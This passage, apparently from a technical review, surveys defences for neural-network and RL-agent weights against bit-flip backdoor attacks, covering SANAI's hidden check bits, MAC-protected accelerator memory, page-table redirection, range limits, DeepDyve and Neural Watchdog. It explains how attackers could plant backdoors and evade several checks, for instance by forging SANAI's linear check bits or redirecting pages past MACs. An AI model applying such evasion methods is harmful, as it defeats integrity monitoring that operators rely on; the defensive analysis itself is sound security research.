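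2. It selects the most fragile layers, up to a set share of the weights, usually between 10% and 40%.
3. It takes the top three to five bits of each selected weight and puts the weights into groups. Against attacks, the keyed shuffle determines the groups.
4. It computes check bits for each group with a BCH code, a relative of the Hamming code that can repair several errors.
5. It hides the check bits in the low-order bits of the remaining layers, which Rahaman and colleagues call carriers.

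In its simplest form, step 5 replaces the lowest bit of a carrier weight with β ⊕ z, where β is a check bit and z is a bit of a random-looking sequence generated from the key. Anyone with the key can generate z again and recover β. When the machine reads the weights, it recovers the check bits and uses them to repair the top bits.

In the experiments, each carrier weight holds five hidden bits. On CIFAR images, this left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. An operator would still need to remeasure a policy's return, because small changes to the weights could alter close decisions. The file's hash also changes, so the trainer has to sign the protected version.

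The hidden bits stayed readable when Rahaman and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers at learning rates of up to 0.001. But if an agent keeps learning, its check bits still match the old weights. The decoder would undo a learned change in a protected bit as if it were damage, so the operator would have to embed new check bits after each update.

### When a group becomes unrepairable

The strong version of the code uses 88 check bits for 48 data bits and repairs up to t = 12 flips per group. The light version uses 32 check bits for 96 data bits and repairs up to four. If each of n exposed bits flips independently with probability p, the number of flips X follows a binomial distribution, and the repair fails with probability

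P(X > t) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Take the strong code at an error rate of 6%. Rahaman and colleagues set n to 48, because they assume that errors hit the data bits but not the carriers. A group then has 2.9 flips on average, and the probability of exactly 13 is

1.93 × 10¹¹ × 0.06¹³ × 0.94³⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶

Adding the terms for 14 or more flips gives a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about three groups in a million. The probability rises to 0.35% at a 12% error rate and to 15% at a 20% error rate.

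The low failure probability depends on the carriers being clean. If errors also hit the 88 check bits, n becomes 136, and the failure probability at a 6% error rate rises from 3.4 in a million to 6.6%.

The paper makes mistakes in applying the formula. It gives a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at an error rate of 3%, higher than at 6%, which is impossible. The formula gives about 10⁻⁹ at 3%. The paper also calls the light code's failure probability at 6% small, but it works out at 69%.

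### Results under random errors

Rahaman and colleagues say in their summary that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of the original at error rates of up to 12%, but the results in their tables are more mixed. Of 13 combinations of image classifier and dataset, eight lost at most 1.3 points at an error rate of 12%, and the other five lost between 2 and 10. The tables for language models stop at an error rate of 8%. At only 6%, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this drop to check bits that did not fit into the carriers and were stored in the damaged layers.

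All these tests put errors only in the protected layers. When the carriers also had errors at the same 12% rate, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 93.1% when the carriers had no errors and 10.8% without protection.

An error rate of 12% is also far beyond what Rowhammer has achieved, since even 377,000 flips per gigabyte amount to only 0.0044% of the bits. Rates as high as 12% are more relevant to chips that save power by running at low voltage. Against an attacker, the location of the flips matters more than their number.

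E3-CODE (2026) also hides check bits in the weights, but treats all layers and bit positions alike and uses no key. Rahaman and colleagues compared both schemes under error bursts at a 6% rate. They took the figures for E3-CODE and a stronger variant, E3-CODE-H, from the original paper. The last column is the average share of clean accuracy each scheme kept over eight settings.

| Scheme | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | Accuracy kept |
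|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CODE | 78.8% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 81.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 94% |
| SANAI | 94.5% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 97% |

Much of SANAI's lead in the first three columns comes from better starting networks. Its ResNet-18 scored 95% on CIFAR-10 before any errors, compared with 82% for the ResNet-18 in the E3-CODE tests. The last column, where SANAI leads E3-CODE-H by three points, is a fairer comparison, though it may still favour SANAI if the carriers stayed free of errors in these tests too.

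### Results under targeted attacks

The attacks in the next table flip bits chosen to do as much damage as possible. The first four rows show classification accuracy, and the last three show MMLU scores.

| Attack | Network | Without SANAI | With SANAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search, 500 flips | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| Same | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| Same | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 64.1% |
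| Same | EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| SilentStriker, 160 flips | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.0% | 70.0% |
| AttentionBreaker, 10 flips, 40% of weights protected | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| Same, 20% protected | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.0% | 27.0% |

AttentionBreaker flips only sign bits. In the language-model tests, each group of the strong code contains 12 weights and therefore 12 sign bits, which is the most errors the code can repair in a group. The code can so repair any number of sign flips in the protected layers. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recovered the original score exactly.

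SANAI fails in the last row because all ten flips hit a layer outside the protected 20%. When Rahaman and colleagues raised the share to 30%, the protection covered that layer and the score returned to 71.0%. Progressive bit search caused a similar problem for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The code repaired every protected group, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of damage in the unprotected 90% of the network.

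An attacker who knows how the weights are grouped can also overload individual groups. On the small language model Qwen2-0.5B, roughly 600 bit flips targeted this way did as much damage as 26 flips on an unprotected copy. With the keyed shuffle, an attacker without the key did no lasting damage even with 1,300 flips.

### Would SANAI detect a backdoor?

None of the four attacks in these experiments uses a trigger. The closest to a backdoor is T-BFA, which makes a classifier label one chosen class as another. SANAI reduced T-BFA's success rate from 93–98% to 0–8%, because 97% of the flips landed in the final layer, which SANAI protected. An attacker planting a backdoor may be able to avoid the protected layers, because SANAI, like HASHTAG, does not protect the layers that matter least on ordinary inputs.

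SANAI can fail to detect flips in the top bits of a carrier weight. If an 8-bit carrier weight holds hidden check bits in its five lowest positions, flipping one of its top three bits changes the weight by 32, 64 or 128 steps but leaves the check bits unchanged. The decoder therefore finds no error in the protected layers.

The example Atari policy would be hard to cover. If K top bits per weight are protected and each carrier weight holds five hidden bits, the largest share of the weights that a code with k data bits and c check bits can protect is

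5k / (5k + Kc)

The limit is 240/504, or 48%, for the strong code with three top bits per weight, and 79% for the light code with four. The policy's fully connected layer holds 95% of the weights, so it exceeds both limits and would probably have to serve as the carrier. About 70% of the numbers that an InfrectroRL edit changes are in that layer. Rahaman and colleagues can exceed the limit by storing some check bits in the protected layers, but they did not test a network with so large a share of its weights in one layer.

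The hardware checker, which adds 0.41% to the chip's area, is better suited to finding backdoors. It covers every layer. For each block of 16 weights, it computes 14 check bits from the top seven bits of every weight and stores them in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. It detects any change of up to four bits in a block and misses a larger random change with a probability of about 1 in 16,000. It flags errors without repairing them, because a version that also made repairs got 44% to 47% of blocks wrong when they contained more errors than it could correct. The evaluation used a small image classifier and a simulated chip design.

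An attacker who can write to memory could still fool this checker without knowing the key. Let P(w) be the check bits for weights w. BCH codes are linear, so P(w ⊕ e) = P(w) ⊕ P(e) for any pattern of changes e. The stored value is P(w) ⊕ z, where z again comes from the key. The attacker flips the chosen bits in the weights and then flips the stored check bits wherever P(e) has a 1:

(P(w) ⊕ z) ⊕ P(e) = P(w ⊕ e) ⊕ z

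The result is the value the circuit requires for the altered weights. The attacker needs the block layout, which follows the order in which the processor fetches the weights, but not z. Rahaman and colleagues present their scheme as fault tolerance with light access control and don't claim a cryptographic guarantee.

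## Authenticated memory in processors and accelerators

An attacker can evade SANAI's hardware checker but cannot forge a message authentication code (MAC) without the key. A processor that checks a MAC on every read from memory will detect any bit flip in a weight. Intel has sold processors with this protection, and researchers have designed versions with lower overhead for neural-network accelerators. But most of these designs tie each MAC to a physical address, so the MAC still matches if a corrupted page table directs the processor to the wrong physical address.

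### One protected read

The protection engine divides DRAM into blocks, usually of 64 bytes, which hold 16 weights of 32 bits. Whenever the chip writes a block, it also computes and stores a MAC. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MGX*, a design for protecting accelerator memory, write it as

MAC = H_K(V ‖ PA ‖ VN)

H_K is a hash function with the secret key K, V is the block as stored in DRAM, PA is its physical address, and VN is a version number that increases each time the chip writes to that address. A later read has four steps.

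1. The processor requests the block at address PA, and the memory returns V and the stored MAC.
2. The engine on the chip obtains the version number the block should have.
3. It computes the MAC again from V, PA and VN.
4. If the two MACs match, the weights go on to the arithmetic units. If they differ, the chip stops the computation.

If an attacker flips one bit in a block of weights, V changes and the MACs no longer match. The attacker cannot compute the correct MAC without K, and a random guess at an 8-byte MAC succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. The check would therefore catch both FlipVLA's 68 flips and the triple flips that ECC repairs wrongly.

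Including a block's address in the MAC calculation lets the engine detect when an attacker overwrites the block with another genuine block and its MAC. The engine computes the MAC using the address of the overwritten block, so the result does not match the copied MAC.

The version number stops a replay, in which an attacker records a block and its MAC and puts them back after the chip has written newer data. Without it, someone with access to the memory bus could restore a backdoored policy after an operator had discovered the backdoor and loaded a corrected policy into the same memory.

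Like ECC, MACs do not restrict what the chip itself writes, so the chip computes valid MACs for a policy backdoored with InfrectroRL when it loads the policy. The system also needs access control to decide which programs may write to the policy's memory.

### Why replay needs a tree

The version number is useful only if the attacker cannot also restore an old one. A processor with gigabytes of memory has too many version numbers to hold on the chip, so it stores them in DRAM. An attacker could then restore the old block, MAC and version number together, and all three would match.

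An integrity tree prevents an attacker from replaying old memory contents. In a common form, the chip packs eight version numbers into a 64-byte line and gives the line its own MAC, which also depends on a version number one level up. Eight of those higher version numbers form another line, and so on up to a single line, the root, which never leaves the chip. To replay one block, the attacker would have to replay every line above it, including the root, which the attacker cannot reach.

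The example Atari policy fills 105,483 blocks, so its MACs take up about 844 kB. The tree has six levels, with 13,186 lines at the bottom, then 1,649, 207, 26, 4 and 1. Without the root, the tree takes up another 965 kB. Reading the whole policy once therefore means reading 27% more data.

In *SeDA*, another accelerator design, Xuan, Wang and colleagues simulated this kind of protection on 13 networks and found that it increased memory traffic by 28% to 30%. In simulations without the stored version numbers and tree, the increase was about 12.5%, the size of an 8-byte MAC relative to a 64-byte block.

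A single read can cause much more memory traffic than the average. If none of the extra data is in an on-chip cache, the processor makes seven reads instead of one: the block, its MAC and five lines of the tree. Caches help less with neural networks than with ordinary programs, because a network typically uses all its weights before it uses the first ones again. In *TNPU*, Lee, Kim and colleagues simulated a tree on two accelerators and measured average slowdowns of 21.1% and 17.3% over 14 workloads. The worst case, a network that reads its data in small pieces, was 63.2% slower.

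### Weights that stay the same

A deployed policy does not need the integrity tree because running it does not update its weights. Hua and colleagues use this property in MGX, where all the weights share one version number that the accelerator keeps on the chip. The attacker cannot change that number, and there is no older block with the same number to replay. When the operator loads a new policy, the number goes up by one, so every block of the old policy fails the check.

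Memory that holds weights may earlier have held other data, such as a layer's intermediate results. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a related design, starts the version numbers of weights with a 1 and those of intermediate results with a 0, so old results cannot be mistaken for weights.

Agents that keep learning can use nearly the same method. Each training update writes every weight once, so a single number that increases with each update is still enough. A robot that trains only its output layers would need two numbers, one for the fixed layers and one for the output layers.

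Without a tree, the MACs account for all the remaining overhead, and they can cover larger blocks. With one MAC per 512 bytes, the example policy needs 105 kB of them. SeDA goes further and combines the MACs of all n blocks in a layer into one:

M = MAC₁ ⊕ MAC₂ ⊕ … ⊕ MACₙ

The example network has six layers, so six such values take up 48 bytes and easily fit on the chip. The accelerator then reads nothing extra from DRAM. It computes the MAC of each block as the weights arrive, combines these MACs, and compares the result with the stored value at the end of the layer.

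The order of the blocks doesn't affect M, so if each MAC depended only on a block's contents, an attacker could rearrange the blocks within a layer without changing M. Xuan and colleagues therefore also include the block's address, version number, layer number and index within the layer in each MAC.

The table compares the overhead for the example policy and for a robot model with seven billion 16-bit weights, or 14 GB.

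| Protection | Storage, example policy | Storage, robot model | Extra data per full read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC per 64 bytes, with tree | 1.8 MB | 3.75 GB | 27% |
| MAC per 64 bytes, shared version number | 844 kB | 1.75 GB | 12.5% |
| MAC per 512 bytes, shared version number | 105 kB | 219 MB | 1.6% |
| MAC per layer, kept on the chip | 48 bytes | A few kB | None |

Even the option with the most overhead, the tree and MACs, would be fast enough for the Atari agent. Reading the policy takes 0.68 milliseconds at 10 GB per second, the bandwidth of the phone chip in the SeDA simulations. The tree and MACs would add 0.18 milliseconds to a decision that can take 67 milliseconds, though the robot model has far less time to spare.

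An accelerator may not need to read a small policy from DRAM again after loading it. Google's first TPU, which Xuan and colleagues used as the model for their server chip, has 24 MB of on-chip memory. An accelerator with that much memory could check each block once during loading and keep the whole 6.75 MB policy on the chip, so later bit flips in DRAM would have no effect. The phone chip has only 480 kB, so it would have to fetch most of the weights again for each decision. It could still keep the intermediate results on the chip, since the largest set takes up 51 kB.

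Using one MAC for a whole layer also delays verification. The accelerator uses the layer's weights before the check on them finishes, so the agent should not carry out the action until the check is complete. SeDA also allows one MAC for the entire model, in which case the check finishes only at the end of the network's calculation.

### Five accelerator designs

Besides MGX, GuardNN and TNPU, two designs use MACs that cover whole layers. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) added a small circuit that generates version numbers from the regular order in which a network accesses memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extended SeDA with a new method for choosing block sizes. All slowdowns below are relative to an unprotected accelerator.

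| Design | Data covered by one MAC | Source of version numbers | Slowdown | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Usually 512 bytes | Program on the accelerator's control processor | 3.2% | Encryption and integrity, simulated |
| GuardNN, prototype | No MACs | Counters on the accelerator | 0.3% to 1.8% | Encryption only, measured |
| GuardNN, simulation | 512 bytes | Counters on the accelerator | Under 2% | Encryption and integrity |
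| TNPU | 64 bytes | Protected software on the main processor | About 9% to 10% | Encryption and integrity, simulated |
| Seculator | One layer | Circuit on the accelerator | About 5% to 10% | Encryption and integrity, simulated |
| Extended SeDA | One layer or the whole model | Not spelled out; builds on MGX and TNPU | Under 1% | Encryption and integrity, simulated |

The figures for TNPU and Seculator are calculated from published comparisons. TNPU ran 10.0% and 7.5% faster than tree-based designs that were 21.1% and 17.3% slower than no protection. In the first case, its running time was therefore 1.211/1.100, or about 1.10, times that of an unprotected design. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that Seculator is 16% faster than the closest competing design, presumably TNPU, which they found to be 22% slower than no protection. Seculator's figure is a range because "22% slower" could mean a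 22% longer running time or a 22% lower speed.

GuardNN's prototype on a reprogrammable chip only encrypts memory, so the abstract's claim of effective protection at an overhead of less than 2% does not cover integrity checks. The overhead with those checks is also below 2%, but that figure comes from a simulation. Hua and colleagues wanted to keep users' data private, and they argue that encryption is enough for that purpose. Detecting a backdoor requires the integrity checks, and encryption adds little for a policy whose weights are public.

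In Shrivastava and Sarangi's own simulation, running GuardNN was 44% slower than running without protection. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the block size. They gave GuardNN one MAC per 64-byte block and no cache for MACs, because they consider 512-byte blocks impractical when one layer reads data in a different order from the layer that wrote it. This objection applies more to intermediate results than to weights. A policy's weights stay in place, and the accelerator can read them in the same order for every decision, so large blocks should suit them well.

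In Hua and colleagues' simulations of MGX, conventional protection slowed inference by 24%. Generating version numbers on the chip reduced the slowdown to 8%, using larger blocks instead reduced it to 16%, and doing both reduced it to 3.2%. Xuan and colleagues also simulated MGX and got slowdowns of about 11% with 64-byte blocks and 3% to 4% with 512-byte blocks, close to Hua and colleagues' results.

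The SeDA simulations included AlphaGoZero, a Go-playing network trained by reinforcement learning. They measured its speed and memory traffic but did not test whether the protection would stop a backdoor.

GuardNN can sign each output so that a remote user can verify it. Exporting and signing an output took 7 milliseconds on the prototype. Hua and colleagues suggest hiding this delay by starting on the next input in the meantime, but an agent acting in a loop often cannot do this because its next observation depends on the action it has just chosen. It must either wait for the signature or act before anyone has verified the output.

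### What current processors and GPUs verify

As far as is publicly known, operators cannot yet buy any of these five designs. The closest product was the original version of Intel's SGX, a trusted environment that protected a region of main memory with MACs and an integrity tree. The region could be at most 128 MB, later 256 MB, which is plenty for the example policy. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that Intel dropped this version from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors. The server version of SGX can encrypt up to 512 GB of memory, but its hardware does not check integrity or prevent replay.

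Encryption without MACs can leave a bit-flip backdoor fully intact. MGX and GuardNN encrypt a piece of data U as

V = U ⊕ AES_K(PA ‖ VN)

where AES is a standard cipher. Decryption applies the same ⊕ again, so flipping a bit of V flips the same bit of U. An attacker who knows the policy's weights can choose flips exactly as if the memory were unencrypted. GuardNN's encryption-only prototype would have this weakness.

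Server SGX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, so flipping one stored bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block when it is decrypted. If the block holds four 32-bit weights, they would become random numbers, each with an even chance of being 2 or larger in absolute value. The chance that at least one would be that large is 15 in 16, so the policy would probably break visibly. This makes a precise backdoor much harder to plant with bit flips, but the processor would not report the change.

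Confidential GPUs, which run programs in a trusted environment, protect memory mainly by preventing attackers from reaching it. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts and authenticates data arriving from the main processor, and blocks other software from reading or writing its protected memory. It then stores the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside its package. ECC checks this memory for errors, but the GPU does not compute MACs over it or maintain an integrity tree.

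This design protects against someone who taps a memory bus, but gives less assurance against bit flips in HBM. A confidential GPU often serves only one customer at a time, which should make it harder for a hostile neighbour to hammer its memory. A GPU that encrypts its memory does not necessarily verify its integrity, so an operator choosing a newer GPU should look for a specific statement that it does.

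### A genuine block from the wrong page

InfRLhammer, which cut agents' return sharply in simulation, changes the page table without changing the weights. Suppose the example policy occupies consecutive physical frames starting at 5,000. Its page 700, which holds part of the fully connected layer, is then in frame 5,700. If an attacker flips the bit worth 8 in the frame number of that page's page-table entry, the entry points to frame 5,708, which holds the policy's page 708.

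When the processor needs a weight from page 700, it fetches a block from frame 5,708. The memory returns that block with its MAC, which the chip computed from the block's contents, address and version number. The engine recomputes the MAC and finds a match. All 64 blocks in the page pass, and the processor uses 1,024 wrong weights. An integrity tree doesn't detect the error either, because each block is the latest version at its address.

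The attacker may also be able to use pages that don't belong to the policy. A general-purpose processor generates valid MACs for everything it writes, including another program's data. An attacker could therefore put edited copies of a few policy pages (InfrectroRL changes fewer than 20) in their own memory and flip bits in the page table so that it points to the copies. The flips would have to produce the right frame numbers, but the attacker could try to choose frames that make this easier. In MGX, the copies would also need the right key and version number.

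The first of three protections that can catch a redirected page is to keep the page table in authenticated memory. An entry with a flipped bit then fails its message authentication code (MAC) check when the processor reads it. However, a compromised operating system can still redirect the page by writing a new entry in the normal way, because the chip will give that entry a valid MAC.

The second is a reverse page map, which TNPU adopts from SGX and extends to all of physical memory. It records which protected program owns each frame and which virtual page belongs there. The processor checks the map whenever it loads a new translation from the page table. In the example, the entry for frame 5,708 lists page 708, but the processor is looking up page 700, so it rejects the translation. It would also reject a frame that belongs to the attacker. TNPU stores the map in a region with a full integrity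 tree, which detects any changes made by bit flips or the operating system.

The third is to tie the MAC to the weight's place in the network, as SeDA does with its layer numbers and block indices. The accelerator's own program supplies these numbers, so they do not depend on the page table. The block from page 708 has a MAC for its own index, so it fails the check when the accelerator expects the block from page 700. Xuan and colleagues added the indices to stop attackers from reordering data in memory. They did not test page-table attacks, but the same check should work here.

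The MACs must cover the index to detect a swap of two pages. Suppose the page table now maps page 700 to frame 5,708 and page 708 to frame 5,700. The accelerator reads the same blocks from the same physical addresses, but in a different order. If the MACs covered only contents, address and version number, the layer's combined value would stay the same and the check would miss the swap. Including the index changes the MACs of all 128 blocks in the two pages.

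The table covers the other checks using the same reasoning. The last column is for an attacker who controls the operating system but not the checking program or hardware.

| Check | Page table changed by bit flips | Page table rewritten by the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file at load | Misses | Misses |
| Hash of the original physical frames | Misses | Misses |
| Hash read through the policy's page table | Catches | Catches, unless the attacker restores the table during the check |
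| RADAR or HASHTAG on the weights as fetched | Almost always catches, in the layers checked | Same |
| SANAI's hidden check bits | Probably catches, but cannot repair a whole page | Same |
| ECC | Repairs one flip per word, usually reports more | Misses |
| MACs and tree over the weights only | Misses | Misses |
| MACs and tree over all memory | Catches | Misses |
| Reverse page map | Catches | Catches |
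| MACs with layer number and block index | Catches | Catches |

An accelerator that uses physical addresses directly has no page table to corrupt. Ordinary GPUs have page tables, and their makers do not appear to document a reverse map for them. An operator can still catch a redirected page by running the hash on the GPU, through the policy's page table.

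## Detecting corrupted weights from what the policy computes

Monitoring the policy's calculations might expose a backdoor learned in training, which a signed hash cannot do, and it requires no stored copy of the weights. The simplest monitors check that calculated values stay within their usual range. Others compare the policy's choices with those of a smaller network or look for unusual neuron activity. However, a backdoor leaves little trace in the calculations until its trigger appears, whereas a memory check can find altered weights before then.

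### Range limits

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) designed a range check for policies that steer drones and other moving agents. After training, the designer records the smallest and largest weight in each layer, a and b, and widens the limits by 10%. While the policy runs, the hardware tests whether each weight w satisfies

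1.1a ≤ w ≤ 1.1b

If a weight fails the check, the hardware raises an alarm and skips the operations that use it, which amounts to setting the weight to zero. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so this is usually a good repair. The example Atari policy has six layers, so its limits would take 48 bytes.

The check works only if the number format can represent values well outside the layer's range. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, which puts the limits at ±0.55, and one bit flips in a weight of 0.02. The fixed-point format in the table, which Wan and colleagues tested on a drone, has a sign bit, four integer bits and eleven fraction bits.

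| Format | Flipped bit | New value | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit float | sign | −0.02 | No |
| 16-bit fixed-point | highest whole-number bit | 8.02 | Yes |
| 16-bit fixed-point | highest fraction bit | 0.52 | No |
| 8-bit integer, steps of 0.004 | sign | −0.492 | No |

The 8-bit format covers only −0.512 to 0.508, so no bit flip can move a weight outside the limits. RADAR, the two-bit checksum, would detect the last flip in the table.

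Designers can also set limits on activations, the numbers that neurons output, but small formats cause the same problem there. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, tested such limits on an 8-bit image classifier. None of the faults that changed the classifier's answer pushed the largest activation above its normal maximum. (This is a different group from the one behind RADAR.)

Range limits should do better against InfrectroRL, at least as published, because the attack's hidden path relies on weights of 12, which are far larger than normal. However, the limits are also a kind of reference value. If an operator derives them from a file that the attacker has already edited, they will allow weights of 12.

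An attacker could also stay within the weight limits by spreading the amplification over more neurons. With weights capped at 0.55, amplifying a signal twelvefold from one layer to the next takes about 22 neurons in the first of the two. The first layer of the example policy has only 32 filters, so taking over 22 of them would probably ruin ordinary play. But a weaker signal might be enough, and the attacker can test that in advance.

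Checking weights against per-layer limits would mostly fail to detect InfRLhammer, which replaces blocks of the policy's weights with other blocks from the same policy. Because one layer holds 95% of the example policy's weights, most replacements would come from the same layer as the weights they replace and fall within its limits.

### Random faults in navigating agents

Wan and colleagues tested their range check on reinforcement learning agents, so it is one of the few defences here with direct evidence. They flipped random bits in the weights of trained policies, at various rates, in two tasks. In Grid World, an agent has to reach a goal in a small maze without hitting an obstacle. In the other task, a simulated drone picks one of 25 actions from each camera image and flies until it collides.

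*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for federated reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn separately and a server averages their weights. It used 12 Grid World agents and four drones.

| Study | Grid World success, with check | Drone flight distance, with check | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents (2021) | 2 times as high | 39% longer | Under 3% |
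| *FRL-FI* (2022) | 3.3 times as high | 1.4 times as long | Under 2.7% |

The 2022 study also considered running three copies of the hardware and taking a majority vote. The extra weight and power would make safe flights shorter than with the range check, by 9.3% on one drone and by 87.8% on the DJI Spark, a small consumer model.

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that improved 3.3-fold succeeded at most about 30% of the time before the repair. The faults in these tests therefore caused damage that any operator would notice. A backdoor causes no such damage until the trigger appears, and the attacker can choose bits whose new values stay in range.

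Both studies also found that a fault affecting a single decision did almost no harm in Grid World, because the agent corrected its course at the next step. The harmful faults were those that stayed in memory and affected every decision. In the 2021 drone tests, the last fully connected layer was the most sensitive to faults. The first two convolutional layers were more resilient, partly because they keep only the largest value in each small area, which discards many errors. The example Atari network has no such step.

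Wan and colleagues detected faults during training by monitoring the agent's return. In Grid World, they flagged a fault when return fell by more than 25%, either within 50 episodes or throughout 50 episodes, depending on the study. In the federated system, a drop in one agent's return suggests a fault in that agent, while a drop in more than half of the agents' returns suggests a fault in the server. The system then restores a saved copy of the weights from the server. With this method, the Grid World success rate stayed above 96%.

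A return monitor of this kind would probably miss a backdoor. InfRLhammer's largest loss of clean return, 21% in Qbert, would not have reached the threshold.

### Training a policy to tolerate bit flips

The third study, *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023), has no detector. Its goal is to save energy by running a drone's processor at a lower voltage. Low voltage makes some on-chip memory cells unreliable, and the same cells fail on every read and write. Several cells can fail in one word, so ordinary error-correcting codes may not correct the errors.

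BERRY trains the policy to cope. At each training step it computes one gradient with the normal weights θ and another with a copy that has random bit flips, then applies both:

θ ← θ − α(Δ + Δ̃)

Here Δ is the normal gradient, Δ̃ the gradient from the damaged copy, and α the learning rate. The table gives the share of simulated flights in which the drone reached its destination, averaged over 500 random fault patterns for each error rate.

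| Share of bits with errors | Ordinary training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

At 77% of the lowest voltage that causes no errors, the processor used 3.43 times less energy than at its normal 1 volt, and the drone's success rate fell by less than one percentage point. The drone also flew more efficiently, because a cooler processor needs a lighter heatsink, and it completed 18.51% more missions per battery charge.

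All three studies tested random faults, which can do much less damage than flips chosen to plant a backdoor. The BERRY policy takes up 1.1 MB, or 8.8 million bits, so an error rate of 0.01% means about 880 flips. These lowered an ordinarily trained policy's success rate by only 4.4 percentage points. FlipVLA needed 68 chosen flips to bring a robot's success rate below 10% whenever the mug was in view, although it attacked a much larger model with a different number format.

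Tolerance to bit flips might even help an attacker. A Rowhammer attack also causes unintended flips, which could lower a fragile policy's return enough to reveal the attack. A policy trained with BERRY would probably maintain its return despite them, so an operator who uses such training has more reason to check the weights directly.

### DeepDyve's second opinion

DeepDyve adds a small checker network, which the designer trains to imitate the main network's answers (distillation). For each input, the device does the following:

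1. It runs both networks.
2. It compares their answers and accepts the main network's answer if they match.
3. If they differ, it runs the main network again and accepts the second answer, whatever it is.

The computing overhead depends on the checker's size and on how often the two networks disagree without any fault:

overhead = F_small / F_big + (1 − P)

F is the number of multiply-and-add operations in each network, and P is the probability that the networks agree. A checker that uses 1% of the main network's computation but agrees only 80% of the time has an overhead of 21%. A checker that uses 5% and agrees 92% of the time has the lowest overhead of the three, at 13%. One that uses 10% and agrees 94% of the time has an overhead of 16%.

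Li and colleagues also gave more weight to dangerous mistakes. Mistaking a "Stop" sign for a "Yield" sign can cause a crash, while the reverse rarely does. On four image datasets, including one of traffic signs, DeepDyve removed up to 90% of the weighted risk with about 10% more computation. An earlier method that repeated parts of the calculation needed 40% more computation to catch 60% of faults on CIFAR-10.

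The third step assumes that the fault will be gone by the second run. But a flipped bit stays in DRAM until something overwrites it, so the second run would use the same corrupted weight and give the same wrong answer, which DeepDyve would accept. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could not repeat a Rowhammer attack in time because it takes minutes to prepare, but the attacker would not need to repeat it. For a policy, DeepDyve would therefore repair mainly one-off faults, which did almost no harm in the Grid World tests.

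Reloading the weights from a trusted file before the second run would solve the problem for bit flips. It would not help if the file already contained the backdoor, so the device would have to treat the disagreement itself as evidence.

However, disagreement is common, and may be more common with a policy than with a classifier, because two different actions can be equally good. Suppose a checker agreed with the example policy on 92% of clean screens. The agent makes about 1.3 million decisions a day, so they would disagree about 100,000 times a day. An alarm could instead require at least eight disagreements in the last ten decisions. If disagreements were independent, chance alone would trigger this alarm about once every 12 days.

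If the trigger appears and InfrectroRL forces one of six actions, a clean checker would pick a different action about five times in six, so the alarm would have a 78% chance of going off within ten decisions, or two-thirds of a second. Successive screens look alike, so real disagreements would come in runs, and the threshold would have to be higher. Li and colleagues did not design DeepDyve for policies, so the agreement rate for an Atari agent is a guess.

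The checker should be free of the backdoor even if the main policy has one. InfrectroRL's hidden path is inactive on clean screens, so a checker that learns from the policy's choices on those screens has no backdoor behavior to copy. The same is probably true of many backdoors learned in training. At 5% of the policy's size, the checker would be about 340 kB, small enough to fit in protected on-chip memory on some devices.

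### Neural Watchdog

A defender could also look for the trigger in the observation, but the trigger may look ordinary. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested a published filter that removes unusual patterns from each screen. In Breakout, the filter removed a white 3 × 3 pixel square but not a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the wall. It also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

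They therefore looked at the neurons instead, and later released their detector as Neural Watchdog. They tested it in a version of MiniGrid where an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding rivers of lava. The trigger was a cross, formed when a short row of lava lined up with the main river. Whenever the cross was present in training, the agent earned a reward of 1 for stepping into the lava and lost 1 for moving toward the goal. After 60 million frames of training with PPO, the backdoored agent reached the goal in about 95% of episodes without the cross, as often as an agent with no backdoor.

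The detector works as follows.

1. The defender runs the policy for 10,000 clean episodes and records the activations of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron, the defender notes a low and a high percentile, for instance the 2nd and the 98th.
3. During operation, the detector counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their limits.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the episode.

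The threshold is necessary because clean activity also goes outside the limits. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each neuron is outside its limits on 4% of clean steps. If steps were independent, about 36 of the 64 neurons would go outside their limits at least once in a 20-step episode.

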